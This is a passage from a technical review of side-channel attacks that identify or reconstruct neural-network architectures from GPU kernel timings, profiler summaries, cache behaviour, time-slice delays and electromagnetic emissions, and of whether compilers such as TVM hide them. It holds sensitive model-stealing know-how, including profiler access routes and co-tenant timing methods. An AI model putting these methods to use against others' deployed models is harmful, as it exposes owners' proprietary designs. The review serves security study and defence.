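| ResNet34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | Yes | 0.144 |

NASNet-large, the hardest case, has many branches.

Much of this accuracy came from taking the usual order of layers into account. When the team classified each kernel by itself, the average error was 0.18 on simple chains of layers and 0.5 on complex networks. Using the order reduced these errors to 0.065 and 0.104. Memory addresses helped less, reducing the error on complex random networks from about 0.12 to 0.10.

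Every version of the method also used memory volumes, so the experiment did not test how well kernel times work alone. The memory volumes also gave the layer dimensions, because the amount of data a ReLU read from main memory almost equalled the size of its input. On the K40, more than 98% of a ReLU's reads missed the cache.

Hu and colleagues tested altered images against ResNet18. They used four substitute models at a time to try to make it misclassify images from ten classes as particular wrong classes.

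| Substitute models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Mixture of other designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The recovered architectures had the wrong dimensions because the team picked them at random from the values consistent with the measured volumes. They still worked much better than other ResNets. The 43% figure suggests that learning only the family also helps an attacker. These results come from one target network, and the benefit could differ for others.

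DeepSniffer relies on designers arranging layers in familiar orders and on the software turning each layer into recognisable kernels. Fusion breaks this link between layers and kernels, so later researchers tried the method on compiled networks.

### A network in training

Leaky DNN (Junyi Wei and colleagues, 2020) targeted networks in training. It combined readings from the GPU's performance counters with the effects of context switching, in which a time-sliced GPU stops one program and starts another. According to Anwar and colleagues, the attack infers a network's layers and hyper-parameters from the time penalties of these switches. *EZClone* (Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) groups Leaky DNN with DeepSniffer among the methods that reconstruct layers from an ordered trace.

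An observer can measure more during training than during inference. Training repeats similar steps many times, and each step includes a forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. But to observe training, the observer has to be on the machine while the owner is still developing the model. A deployed network normally runs only inference, so success against training does not show that the method would work on it.

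### Summaries without kernel order

An observer who only wants to name a known network does not need the order of its kernels. NVIDIA's nvprof can produce a summary listing each kernel's number of calls and its total, average, shortest and longest times. Weiss and colleagues collected such summaries from 36 PyTorch image networks during inference. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, identified all 36 architectures from three numbers in each summary.

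A second method in EZClone replaces PyTorch with an altered copy that turns on the framework's own profiler. The profiler's record contains enough information to reconstruct the network as PyTorch code. This reveals far more than the network's name, but the observer reads it from the record of operations instead of inferring it from timing.

InferNet is the later and larger version of EZClone's summary method. In a profile of ten inferences of the language model RoBERTa on a T4, one matrix-multiplication kernel ran 720 times and another 240 times, or 72 and 24 times per inference. These counts fit a network of 24 identical blocks, which is how the large version of RoBERTa is designed. A summary can therefore show repetition in a network even though it doesn't record the order in which the kernels ran.

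The kernel times also reflect the library's choice of algorithm. GoogLeNet, an image network, spent about 32% of its GPU time in a Winograd convolution kernel, while InceptionV3, from the same family, spent 39% in a Fourier-transform kernel. Such differences help a classifier distinguish related designs.

Anwar and colleagues assembled 60 models from PyTorch and 30 from TensorFlow. By their count, 24 designs appear in both frameworks, so the 90 candidates include about 66 different designs. They ran the models on two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla T4 on Google's Colaboratory service and a Quadro RTX 8000 on a local server. They recorded 20 profiles per model on each GPU, each covering ten inferences on a single blank input. This produced 3,600 profiles and 36,000 inferences in total.

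The main 100% result covers the 60 PyTorch models. The team trained the random forest on three quarters of the profiles and tested it on the rest, or 15 training and 5 test profiles per network. Every network in the test was therefore also in the training data, running on the same kind of GPU with the same software.

Profiles of the same network also varied very little. In a later test on modified networks, most of the classifiers did as well with one training profile per architecture as with 20. An attacker can therefore add a network to the candidate list in just over a minute. The 100% result is also less surprising, because each test profile closely resembled several in the training data.

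The total of 90 overstates the evidence on language models. The 60 PyTorch models include only four language models, two sizes each of RoBERTa and the related XLM-R. Anwar and colleagues profiled GPT-2 and Google's Gemma in TensorFlow but give no separate accuracy for these.

### Which measurements identify the network

The team retrained their classifiers on different parts of the profile to find out which mattered. The random forest's results on the 60 PyTorch models were as follows:

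| Measurements available | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 849 | 100% |
| Kernel statistics only | 447 | 100% |
| Calls from the CPU to the GPU software only | 375 | 100% |
| Clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed only | 27 | 61.3% |
| Presence or absence of features only | 68 | 52.4% |

Knowing which kernels and other events appeared was enough to name the network about half the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The failures probably include networks such as ResNet101 and ResNet152, which are built from the same kinds of layers in different numbers and so can be told apart only by counts or times.

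The calls from the CPU include kernel launches and memory copies. The random forest could identify every network from the counts and times of these calls, without kernel statistics. But k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that looks for the most similar known profiles, scored only 66.4% on the calls, compared with 98.8% on kernel statistics.

The three numbers that were enough for nearly 100% accuracy are the total and average times for `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, a 32-bit matrix-multiplication kernel, and the total time for a kernel that combines partial results after the library has split up a larger calculation. Dividing the first kernel's total time by its average gives the number of times it ran, so the classifier also had a count available.

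Each of these three times is the total for all calls to one named kernel, which the profiler has already separated from the others. To calculate the same numbers, a remote client or a co-tenant would have to know when each call started and stopped, and which kernel it belonged to.

### Other GPUs and frameworks

When the GPU or framework changed between training and testing, naive Bayes identified the exact model more often than the random forest did. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each measurement as independent evidence.

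| Training profiles | Test profiles | Random forest, exact model | Naive Bayes, exact model | Best family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 8000 | T4 | 42.5% | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| T4 | RTX 8000 | 45.3% | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 51.6% | 58.2% | 91.0% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 41.1% | 64.1% | 78.3% |
| Both frameworks | Both frameworks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Differences of a point or so between these figures should not carry much weight. For naive Bayes trained on the T4, Anwar and colleagues report that the first guess was right 74.6% of the time, but that the right answer was among the first five guesses only 74.1% of the time. The two figures cannot come from a single set of predictions, because the first five guesses include the first.

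The two GPUs ran largely the same kernels, but a kernel takes longer on a slower chip. Much of the drop in accuracy between them therefore probably came from differences in running time. The test was also fairly easy, because both GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation. A GPU from a newer generation could run different kernels, and at different speeds.

TensorFlow and PyTorch used largely separate sets of kernels for the same designs, so the training data from one framework lacked many of the kernels in the other. The random forest trained on PyTorch still usually identified the family of a TensorFlow model, and the DeepSniffer experiment suggests that knowing only the family could help an attacker.

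The classifier's training data included both frameworks, so the 100% for mixed profiles does not mean that it learned to recognise an unfamiliar one. Anwar and colleagues suggest additional training data for the GPU problem too, but do not report testing this.

The framework result partly supports the prediction that an observer can learn a compiler's new pattern from examples, since a compiler also replaces a network's kernels. But a compiler can change more than a switch of framework does, because it can merge layers and tune kernels for a particular network.

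### The test on pruned networks

Anwar and colleagues claim that InferNet works after "extensive optimizations"; the optimisation they tested was pruning. They pruned half of the weights in the 56 image networks adapted to ten classes, then trained the networks further. They had trained the classifiers only on the unpruned networks, but the random forest and naive Bayes still identified every architecture correctly.

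The pruning was unstructured. Weiss and colleagues describe pruning as functionally equivalent to setting the least important weights to zero. A network pruned this way can run the same kernels for almost the same time as before.

Anwar and colleagues do not report whether pruning changed which kernels ran or how long they took. Their other scores suggest that any change was small. On the adapted networks, k-nearest neighbours scored 100% before pruning and 96.8% after. Nearest centroid, which compares a profile with the average for each network, fell from 100% to 97.5%. A neural network's score fell further, from 95.2% to 81.3%.

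The experiment therefore supports only the claim that unstructured pruning does not hide an architecture from a profiler. It does not test fusion, autotuning, lower precision or CUDA graphs. InferNet's two most useful features come from a 32-bit library kernel. If an engineer converts the network to 16-bit, or a compiler generates its own matrix multiplication, that kernel may no longer appear in the profile. The observer would then have to find new features in profiles of optimised networks.

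### Who is allowed to use the profiler

Accounts differ on the access such an attack requires. In 2023, Weiss and colleagues called the need for administrator rights nvprof's biggest drawback. InferNet, by the same three researchers and two others, assumes a user without those rights. NVIDIA's access rules partly explain the difference, since they have changed over time and treat kernel times differently from hardware counters.

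The restriction began as a response to *Rendered Insecure*, a 2018 paper by Hoda Naghibijouybari and colleagues that, among other attacks, used GPU performance counters to estimate the number of neurons in a small neural network. NVIDIA (2018) acknowledged that the counters could expose data from other applications, but rated the severity as low (2.2 out of 10) because an attacker needs an account on the machine and cannot exploit the counters remotely. According to NVIDIA, drivers from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows can limit the counters to administrators.

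How much this protects depends on what NVIDIA means by profiling. NVIDIA's *CUPTI*, the documentation for the interface developers use to build profilers, distinguishes tracing, which collects timestamps for events such as kernel launches and memory copies, from profiling, which collects hardware performance metrics for kernels. By these definitions, InferNet's kernel times are tracing data, while the memory volumes that DeepSniffer took from the K40 are profiling data.

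NVIDIA's *CUPTI ERROR INSUFFICIENT PRIVILEGES* describes what an ordinary user can do when the restriction is on. In version 10.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, the user can neither trace nor profile. In version 10.2, tracing works but profiling fails. An ordinary user with version 10.2 could therefore still see how long each kernel took, but could not read the memory counters. The rules for NVIDIA's Visual Profiler changed in the same way.

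Anwar and colleagues discuss the restriction without relying on this distinction. They reply that cloud platforms enforce the restriction unevenly, that some installations allow profiling by default, and that older versions of CUDA may still run inside containers, which package a program with the software it needs.

Current practice partly supports their reply. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a 2026 help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, explains that the drivers block ordinary users from the counters by default and that customers can lift the block. From version R610, NVIDIA's drivers let an administrator grant separate permissions for profiling a user's own programs, profiling the whole GPU and tracing the hardware across the whole GPU.

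NVIDIA removed nvprof from *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* and directs users to Nsight Systems for tracing and Nsight Compute for detailed kernel profiling. An attacker could not repeat the InferNet experiment unchanged on that version, but kernel times are still available through other tools.

Access to a profiler also doesn't mean one cloud customer can read another's kernel times. In InferNet's attack, the observer has the target network as an executable file, runs it themselves and profiles that run. A customer could do this when a company sells its model as a program that hides the design. Weiss and colleagues point out that the customer may run such a program on their own machine, where they are the administrator. In that case, NVIDIA's restriction does not protect the model's owner.

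## Experiments on networks that have been compiled

An existing attack recovered little of the architecture when researchers ran it on compiled networks, but attacks that other researchers trained on compiled networks recovered much more. Most of these experiments measured memory traffic, cache use or emissions, so there is less evidence on what timing alone reveals.

### DeepSniffer on networks compiled with TVM

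Trawicki and colleagues tested their prediction that compilation hides the architecture by running DeepSniffer on four networks compiled with TVM and run on an NVIDIA A100. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 classify images, YOLOv4 locates objects in them, and RoBERTa is a language model. DeepSniffer used reads and writes to the L2 cache, which all of the GPU's multiprocessors share, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about timing.

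The team tuned each network with AutoTVM for between 1 and 500 trials, or batches of candidate kernels, and compared the results with those for the same networks untuned. Fidelity, their score for how closely the predicted architecture matched the actual one, fell as the number of trials rose.

| Network | Fidelity without tuning | Fidelity after 500 trials | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.168 | 0.101 | −39.6% |
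| YOLOv4 | 0.222 | 0.126 | −43.3% |

A perfect prediction would score 1, but DeepSniffer scored poorly even before tuning. For YOLOv4, the 43.3% reduction is a loss of only 0.096, so even the untuned prediction would have been of little use to an attacker.

The low starting values may be more important than the drop, but we can't tell from the experiment what caused them. The untuned networks had already gone through TVM, so fusion may have lowered their scores. The change of GPU may have too. Hu and colleagues built DeepSniffer on an NVIDIA K40, which is several generations older than the A100, and Trawicki and colleagues don't mention retraining DeepSniffer. InferNet's classifiers lost much of their accuracy even between two GPUs of the same generation. To separate the two effects, Trawicki and colleagues would have needed to run the same four networks on the A100 in PyTorch, and they report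 no such test.

DeepSniffer also failed on RoBERTa. The team attributes this to operations in language models that were new to DeepSniffer. If so, DeepSniffer would probably have failed on RoBERTa in PyTorch too, so the result doesn't show that compilation protects language models.

Tuning took 83 GPU-hours across all the networks and settings. A company that tunes its networks for speed would spend much of this time anyway, and the tuned network runs faster. Trawicki and colleagues suggest optimising a network again whenever its owner detects an attack, so that the attacker's target keeps changing.

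Tuning could serve as a disguise only if repeating it produced different kernels. Li and colleagues tuned one convolution with AutoTVM for 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same kernel design each time, with very similar cycle counts and memory reads. They concluded that ordinary tuning is too predictable for this purpose. Their result is consistent with the drop in fidelity, because a tuner can change a kernel a great deal in its early trials and then settle on the fastest version it can find. But they tested only one convolution, and a layer with several almost equally fast versions might vary more.

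### Predictors trained on compiled networks

In 2021, Li and colleagues trained an attack on networks compiled with TVM to evaluate their own defence. They first measured how well the attack worked on networks without the defence. Those measurements are the most detailed evidence of what a profiler reveals about a compiled network.

The attack resembles DeepSniffer, but it was trained only on networks compiled with TVM. The team generated 6,000 random networks for images of 32 by 32 pixels and another 6,000 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, mixing convolutions of random sizes with blocks from ResNet and MobileNet. They profiled inference on an NVIDIA GTX 1660 for the small-image networks and on an RTX 3090 for the large-image networks. They trained the attack on four fifths of the networks and measured its error on the rest.

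TVM normally merges normalisation and ReLU into the layer before them, so the team left both out of the sequences the attack had to recover. The attack had to find only convolutions, fully connected layers, max-pooling layers and softmax, the operation that turns a classifier's final numbers into probabilities. Each of these still has its own kernel after fusion. With four layer types instead of seven, the task was easier than DeepSniffer's. The experiment also didn't test whether an observer could tell which activation followed a convolution.

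The team trained five sizes of recurrent network on each of three sets of measurements. The ranges below cover the five sizes.

| Measurements for each kernel | Sequence error, small images | Sequence error, large images |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 |
| Cycles and main-memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 |
| Cycles, main-memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 |

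With every counter available, the attack made at most about one mistake per hundred layers, so compiling with TVM did almost nothing to hide these four layer types from an observer with a full profile. With cycles alone, the attack needed 8 to 13 corrections per hundred layers on the small-image networks and 18 to 30 on the large-image ones. Kernel times still revealed much of the layer order after compilation, but much less accurately than the full profile.

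The cycle count is close to a timing measurement but differs from it because the counter the team recorded adds up the cycles during which each multiprocessor was active. A kernel that keeps half of the multiprocessors busy for 10 µs therefore gets the same count as one that keeps all of them busy for 5 µs, even though it takes twice as long. Conversely, two 5 µs kernels that keep different numbers of multiprocessors busy get different counts, even though they take the same time.

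The figures are also a best case for the attacker. The profiler ran each kernel repeatedly to get accurate counts, and the team chose this method to test their defence against the strongest possible attacker. An observer without a profiler would have noisier data.

The validation networks came from the same random generator as the training networks. Published designs were harder to recover, and the predictors without cache counters did poorly on VGG19, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 for large images. Li and colleagues give no error rates for these cases, but they dropped those predictors from that part of the study and kept three that used the cache counters. The error of 0.178 to 0.303 for cycles alone therefore probably understates the error on networks that companies use.

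### Channel counts from kernel measurements

For layer dimensions, the same team collected measurements from about 50,000 convolutions and trained random forests to predict the numbers of input and output channels. They scored each prediction by adding its two relative errors:

error = |*c* − *c*\*| / *c*\* + |*j* − *j*\*| / *j*\*

Here *c* and *j* are the predicted numbers of input and output channels, and *c*\* and *j*\* are the true numbers.

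| Measurements for each kernel | Error, small images | Error, large images |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles only | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Cycles and main-memory traffic | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cycles, main-memory traffic and cache counters | 0.014 | 0.023 |

For a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels, an error of 0.16 could mean estimates of 69 and 138, and an error of 0.46 could mean estimates of 79 and 157. Channel counts are usually round numbers such as 64 or 128, so an attacker could often correct the first pair of estimates but would have more trouble with the second.

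The running-time bound helps explain why memory traffic made such a difference. The number of operations in a convolution depends on the product of its input and output channel counts, so with the same filter size and number of positions, a convolution from 64 channels to 128 needs as many operations as one from 128 to 64. If arithmetic sets the running time, both take equally long. But the first reads half as much input and writes twice as much output, so the memory counters can distinguish them.

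Timing gave better estimates of channel counts on the large-image networks and of layer order on the small-image ones. Convolutions on small images often have too little work to fill the GPU, so adding channels may hardly change their running time. That might explain the poor channel estimates, but Li and colleagues also used a different GPU for each image size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of image size from that of the GPU.

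### Recovering layers from fused kernels

Leaving normalisation and ReLU out of the predicted layers avoids the main problem that fusion creates. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) address that problem directly in *Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks*. According to the abstract, earlier attacks fail once a compiler such as TVM has fused a network's operations. The team proposes a two-phase attack trained on TVM-optimised networks.

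The first phase uses a recurrent network to infer which operations the target network performed. The recurrent network learns the patterns that fusion creates within and between layers. It uses multi-head attention to weigh measurements from several parts of the trace when processing each one, then predicts the distribution of operations.

In the second phase, another model learns how operations and layers follow one another as the network runs, and uses this to predict the layer sequence from the operations.

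Separating the two steps could help, as a block of ResNet34 shows. A compiler may run the block's seven layers as two kernels. An observer might start by inferring that the first kernel contains a convolution and a ReLU, and that the second contains a convolution, an addition of another array and a ReLU. The observer would then have to expand these five operations into seven layers. The missing two are normalisations, which no measurement can reveal once the compiler has built them into the convolutions' weights. A model can still add them correctly if it has learned that a normalisation usually follows a convolution in this position.

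So a low error on fused networks can come partly from knowledge of common designs. That is enough for an attacker whose target follows the usual conventions. It would be less reliable for a network that omits normalisation, because its kernels could look the same as those of a network with it.

Sun and colleagues also encode their data in a new way, because existing methods had trouble converging on a solution when inferring the layers of optimised networks. Retraining an old attack may therefore not be enough. Li and colleagues did get a DeepSniffer-style predictor to work on TVM networks, but they had removed the fused layers from its training labels.

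The abstract reports that the new attack outperforms the best existing methods, but it doesn't name those methods or give any error rates. It also describes the attack as the first to recover both convolutional and recurrent networks effectively through a side channel. It describes the input only as "GPU traces", which could mean kernel times, memory counters or both. The work is therefore evidence that an observer can learn to recover an architecture despite TVM's operator fusion, but not that timing alone would be enough.

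### Why an attack can fail on a pattern that still identifies the network

Suppose networks A, B and C take 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds to run before compilation, and 6, 9 and 14 milliseconds afterwards. An observer who knows only the old times, and picks the closest match, answers A every time because all three new times are closest to 10. That observer is right about only one of the three networks. An observer who has timed compiled copies of the networks can identify all three, just as was possible before compilation.

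Now suppose that A and B both take 6 milliseconds after compilation, while C takes 14. No amount of training will let an observer tell A from B by time. If the three networks are equally likely, the observer can identify the right one at most two-thirds of the time on average.

The general formula for the best possible accuracy is

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> P(*a*) × P(*t* | *a*)

P(*a*) is the probability that the target has architecture *a*, and P(*t* | *a*) is the probability that architecture *a* produces the trace *t*. For each possible trace, the observer chooses the architecture that most probably produced it. The sum is the observer's overall probability of choosing correctly. In the second example, the 6-millisecond and 14-millisecond traces each contribute 1/3, for a total of 2/3.

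No attack can beat this figure on average, and a badly matched attack can fall far below it. An attack's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on what observers could achieve with the same measurements, but a defence needs evidence of an upper limit. DeepSniffer's low scores on the A100 set a very weak lower limit, so they are compatible with the much better results that Li and colleagues got from predictors trained on compiled networks. No experiment can try every possible attack, but training the attack on compiled networks comes closer to measuring what a defence has to hide.

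An attack that has not been retrained is still realistic, because some attackers don't know the owner's compiler or have no similar GPU. Compilation may protect the network from them in practice, even though the compiled network's timing pattern can be learned. How long that protection lasts depends on how hard it is to discover the owner's software and hardware.

*Streamlining DNN obfuscation to defend against model stealing attacks* (Sun, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing only how a compiler schedules operations on the GPU can protect a network about as well as the best existing obfuscation. The method searches for schedules that mislead an attacker, whereas AutoTVM searches for fast ones. The paper describes the method as independent of the attack, but its value against a determined attacker depends on how well it works when the attacker trains on networks that use the new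 schedules.

### What a decisive comparison would hold constant

A fair test of compilation would compare four combinations of training and test networks. Existing experiments cover three of them.

| The attack trained on | Tested on uncompiled networks | Tested on compiled networks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompiled networks | Hu and colleagues: sequence error of 0.017–0.144 on a K40 | Trawicki and colleagues: fidelity of 0.10 and 0.13 after tuning on an A100 |
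| Compiled networks | Not tested in these experiments | Li and colleagues: sequence error of 0.000–0.303 on a GTX 1660 and an RTX 3090 |

These results don't show how much information compilation removes, because each team used different GPUs and networks. Trawicki and colleagues also used a different score, and Li and colleagues tried to identify fewer types of layer.

A decisive experiment would run the same networks on the same GPU, both uncompiled in PyTorch and compiled. The researchers would train one copy of the attack on the uncompiled runs and another on the compiled runs, with the same number of examples and the same measurements. Both copies would have to identify the same types of layer.

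The compiler would have made the architecture harder to recover if an attack trained and tested on compiled networks did much worse than one trained and tested on PyTorch networks. Testing both attacks on compiled networks would show how much an attacker gains by training on compiled examples. Suppose the attack trained on PyTorch networks has an error of 0.05 on PyTorch networks and 0.80 on compiled ones, while the attack trained on compiled networks has an error of 0.10 on compiled ones. Training on compiled examples would then remove 0.70 of the 0.75 increase in error, so nearly all of the apparent protection would come from the attacker's lack of such examples.

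The test networks should be designs that neither attack was trained on. The researchers should also tune the training and test networks in separate runs, because otherwise an attack could benefit from recognising kernels that a real target wouldn't share with the training networks. To test whether timing alone reveals the architecture, they would repeat every experiment using only kernel durations.

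The GPU experiments described here compiled networks with TVM or TensorRT. XLA, which Google developed for TensorFlow, and PyTorch's torch.compile have their own rules for fusing operations, so an error rate measured on TVM may not apply to them.

### Fifteen TensorRT networks on a Jetson Nano

Horváth and colleagues set an easier problem, because the observer only had to choose the target from a list of 15 TensorRT networks: seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNetMobile. They ran inference on a Jetson Nano, NVIDIA's small computer for devices such as cameras and robots.

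A probe above the chip picked up the emissions. The team made eight versions of each architecture with different random weights, using five to train and validate a classifier and three to test it. The classifier identified the right architecture in 99% of 900 test traces. The test networks' weights were not in the training data, so the classifier must have relied on patterns shared by the versions of each architecture. This matters because an attacker who builds a training set has no access to the target's weights.

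The classifier used the whole trace, which records both the strength of the emissions and the length of the run. The team also compared example traces by eye, which gives some idea of what strength and length each contributed to the classification.

The shape of the emissions was most useful for distinguishing families. The DenseNets resembled one another but differed greatly from the other networks, and NASNetMobile also had a distinctive pattern. The EfficientNets and MobileNets were harder to tell apart by shape because they contain similar blocks.

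Running time was more useful for distinguishing networks within a family. The three DenseNets had similar patterns but could be clearly told apart by their running times. The same was true of the EfficientNets. The networks in each family are scaled versions of one design, and the larger ones require more computation. TensorRT's fusion and choice of kernels did not remove that difference.

The team didn't train a classifier on running times alone, but their comparison allows a rough estimate of how accurate one could be. Two pairs of networks had nearly matching times. If an observer can't separate either pair and all the other networks have distinct times, the observer can recognise 13 different times among the 15 networks. With each network equally likely, the formula for the best possible accuracy gives 13/15, or 87%. The real figure could be higher if the times within each pair differ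 slightly but consistently, or lower if measurement noise makes other networks' times overlap. A longer candidate list would probably contain more networks with nearly matching times.

Observers need to measure running times on the same kind of hardware as the target. In the Jetson Nano traces, MobileNetV2 took longer to run than the original MobileNet, although its designers had found the opposite on a phone's CPU. An observer who relied on the published speeds would have confused the two networks.

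Several conditions made the task easier. The team ran the GPU at 76 MHz, a small fraction of its maximum speed, which gave their equipment more time to record each operation. A signal from the board marked when inference was about to start, so they didn't have to find the beginning of the run. Horváth and colleagues note that their results apply to this GPU and the version of TensorRT they used, and that the attack would fail on an architecture missing from the list.

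They also looked for individual layers in a much smaller network, with three fully connected layers and a ReLU after each. Comparing it with shorter versions let them mark where each layer and each ReLU appeared in the trace. They don't say whether TensorRT had fused each ReLU with the layer before it, so the test leaves open whether emissions can reveal an activation inside a fused kernel. They didn't apply the method to the layers of the 15 large networks.

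*BarraCUDA* (2023), a study of how emissions can expose a network's weights, found a clear boundary between the two convolutions of a network on a Jetson Nano, where the framework ran each convolution as a separate GPU call. Compilers usually keep large convolutions separate too, so an observer of emissions may be able to count them even when the smaller layers have disappeared.

### A CPU experiment in which optimisation created the pattern

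Attacks on CPUs rely on different measurements, but one attack provides a direct example of an optimisation that helps the observer. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that the deep-learning compilers TVM and Glow had turned into standalone programs for an Intel CPU. The observer runs a program on the same machine and shares a cache with the network during inference. By timing access to their own data, they can tell which parts of the cache the network has used.

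Older cache attacks don't work on compiled networks. Many of them monitor a mathematics library that the observer and the target share, but a compiled network contains its own code and doesn't need one. Other attacks assume that the same layer always uses the cache in the same way, but after tuning, the same convolution can use it differently in two networks.

Compilers arrange calculations to make good use of the cache. They split large arrays into blocks, which the network processes one at a time, and choose the block size to suit the layer's dimensions. The network then repeats a short pattern of cache use, and both the pattern and the number of repetitions depend on the layer. Liu and colleagues collected these patterns from other compiled networks and used them to recognise the layers of ResNet18 and VGG16.

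| Cache observed | Compiler | Layer types, ResNet18 / VGG16 | Dimensions and other settings, ResNet18 / VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private to one core | TVM | 95.2% / 88.2% | 96.2% / 89.5% |
| Private to one core | Glow | 94.4% / 81.3% | 71.9% / 87.5% |
| Shared by all cores | TVM | 95.2% / 100% | 92.6% / 100% |
| Shared by all cores | Glow | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

With the private cache, the attack did worse on Glow's programs, which the team attributes to Glow optimising less aggressively. Some layers used nearly every part of the cache and left no recognisable pattern. With the shared cache, the attack no longer did worse on Glow's programs, so the experiment doesn't establish that more optimisation always makes a network easier to recognise. It does show that optimising for speed can remove one source of information while creating another.

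The recovered dimensions also narrowed down how the layers could be connected, which timing rarely reveals. The team calculated that a network of *N* layers can have *N* × 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> arrangements, or about 22 million for the 21 layers they counted in VGG16. One layer can feed another only if its output size matches the other's input size. This rule left 16 possible arrangements for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

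Liu and colleagues think the approach could extend to other hardware with vulnerable caches, but they tested it only on a CPU. GPUs run many more threads at once and arrange their caches differently, so these accuracy figures can't be carried over to them.

### Timing every instruction

Li's cycles-only predictors used one number for each kernel. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more an observer can recover with finer timing. The target networks run inference on an Intel CPU inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. The observer controls the operating system, interrupts the network after almost every instruction and records how long the instruction took. The observer doesn't use memory counters or cache measurements.

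For each of three software libraries, the team trained the attack on 300 random networks and tested it on 100 others. On average, it recovered 97.3% of the components of a network's architecture in Darknet, 96.4% in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% in ONNX Runtime. It found the correct number of layers in every network. It recovered dimensions less reliably. In Darknet, it found the number of filters in a convolution 96% of the time, but the size of a pooling window only 71% of the time.

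A single instruction time carries almost no information, because many instructions take about equally long. But a Darknet trace contained about 4 million instruction times on average, and the order of fast and slow instructions reveals which function is running. The networks in DeepSniffer's experiments typically ran no more than 1,500 kernels, so a complete list of their kernel times is thousands of times shorter than a Darknet trace. Cycles alone therefore gave poor results on large-image networks both because kernel timing is coarse and because of what TVM had changed.

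These networks hadn't gone through the kind of optimisation that TVM applies. Park and colleagues converted their models to TensorFlow Lite "without further optimization" and made the ONNX Runtime versions from those. All three libraries contain ready-made functions for each type of layer. The attacker knows which version of the library the target uses and can study its code in advance, but must repeat the manual part of that analysis when the library changes. A compiler that generates new code for each network would make this preparation harder, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

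## Experiments by a co-tenant who times its own program

A co-tenant's program slows down when someone else uses the same GPU, and the co-tenant can time it without a profiler, performance counters or administrator rights. These experiments are therefore a more direct test than the profiler experiments of what timing alone reveals.

### How delays become a trace

Suppose an observer runs the same small task over and over. It takes 1.0 millisecond (ms) when nothing else is using the GPU. When another customer's network starts, the task takes 1.4, 1.9, 1.4, 1.9 and 1.4 ms. For each run,

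measured time = time alone + delay caused by the other program + noise

so the delays are about 0.4, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 ms. These numbers don't describe any layer, but the alternation suggests that the other program is repeating two kinds of work. An observer who has recorded the same pattern from a known network can guess that the customer is running that network.

The delays reveal different things depending on why the observer's program slows down. If the two programs take turns, the delay includes the length of the other program's turn. If the other program has pushed the observer's data out of a cache, the delay reflects that program's use of memory. On some GPUs, merely starting a kernel slows down other customers' memory reads, so the delay reflects how often kernels start. Researchers have tried all three signals on neural networks, and each time they first had to train a classifier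 on the patterns of known networks running on the same model of GPU.

### The length of a time slice

Kim and colleagues based TIMESLICE-SANDWICH on NVIDIA's default time-slicing. NVIDIA hasn't fully documented how long a slice can last, so the team measured it. They took a task that does almost no work, lengthened it in small steps, and timed it with and without another program on the GPU. The short versions took the same time in both cases. Once the task needed more than about 2 ms, the GPU interrupted it to run the other program, and the measured time jumped. The limit was the same on an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, which are from three different generations.

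A program that has less than 2 ms of work ready uses only part of its slice. When the team ran a matrix multiplication lasting 1.8 ms beside their own task, each interruption delayed that task by about 2.0 ms, of which they attribute 0.2 ms to measurement overhead. By repeating the task, an observer gets a list of the other program's slice lengths. The task hardly uses the GPU's memory or arithmetic units, so the measurement doesn't require the two programs to compete for a cache or any other particular part of the chip.

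The 56 × 56 convolution in the earlier example takes 2.31 µs, so a single 2 ms slice could hold several hundred kernels of that duration. The observer can see how long the program keeps the GPU busy before it pauses or reaches the limit, and how that changes over time, but not where one layer ends and the next begins.

### Twenty networks in training

The team tried to identify 20 image networks while PyTorch trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. There were eight VGG networks, eight members of the ResNet family and four sizes of ShuffleNet V2, a design that saves memory and computation. Each epoch was one pass through 4,000 images. For each network, the team recorded 100 epochs to train a classifier, then 50 more on the same images and 50 on different ones. The classifier was meant to identify the network from the slice lengths in a single epoch.

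| GPU | F1, same images | F1, different images |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The average is 94.40%. Changing the images made little difference, so the classifier was recognising the network and not the pictures.

Some differences between networks are visible in the traces. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern covered more measurements. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 stretched the pattern further and introduced more short slices. For the ResNets, most slices lasted close to the 2 ms limit. The four ShuffleNets have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters. Their patterns covered a similar number of measurements, but the slice lengths differed.

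### What carries over to inference

Kim and colleagues chose training because it is repetitive, but the principle should carry over to inference, since the GPU shares its time between programs during both. They also used the method to recognise websites as Chrome drew them. With 200 candidate sites, the first guess from a recording of one visit was right 92.11% of the time on average. So the method doesn't need hours of repetition, although drawing a web page is very different from inference.

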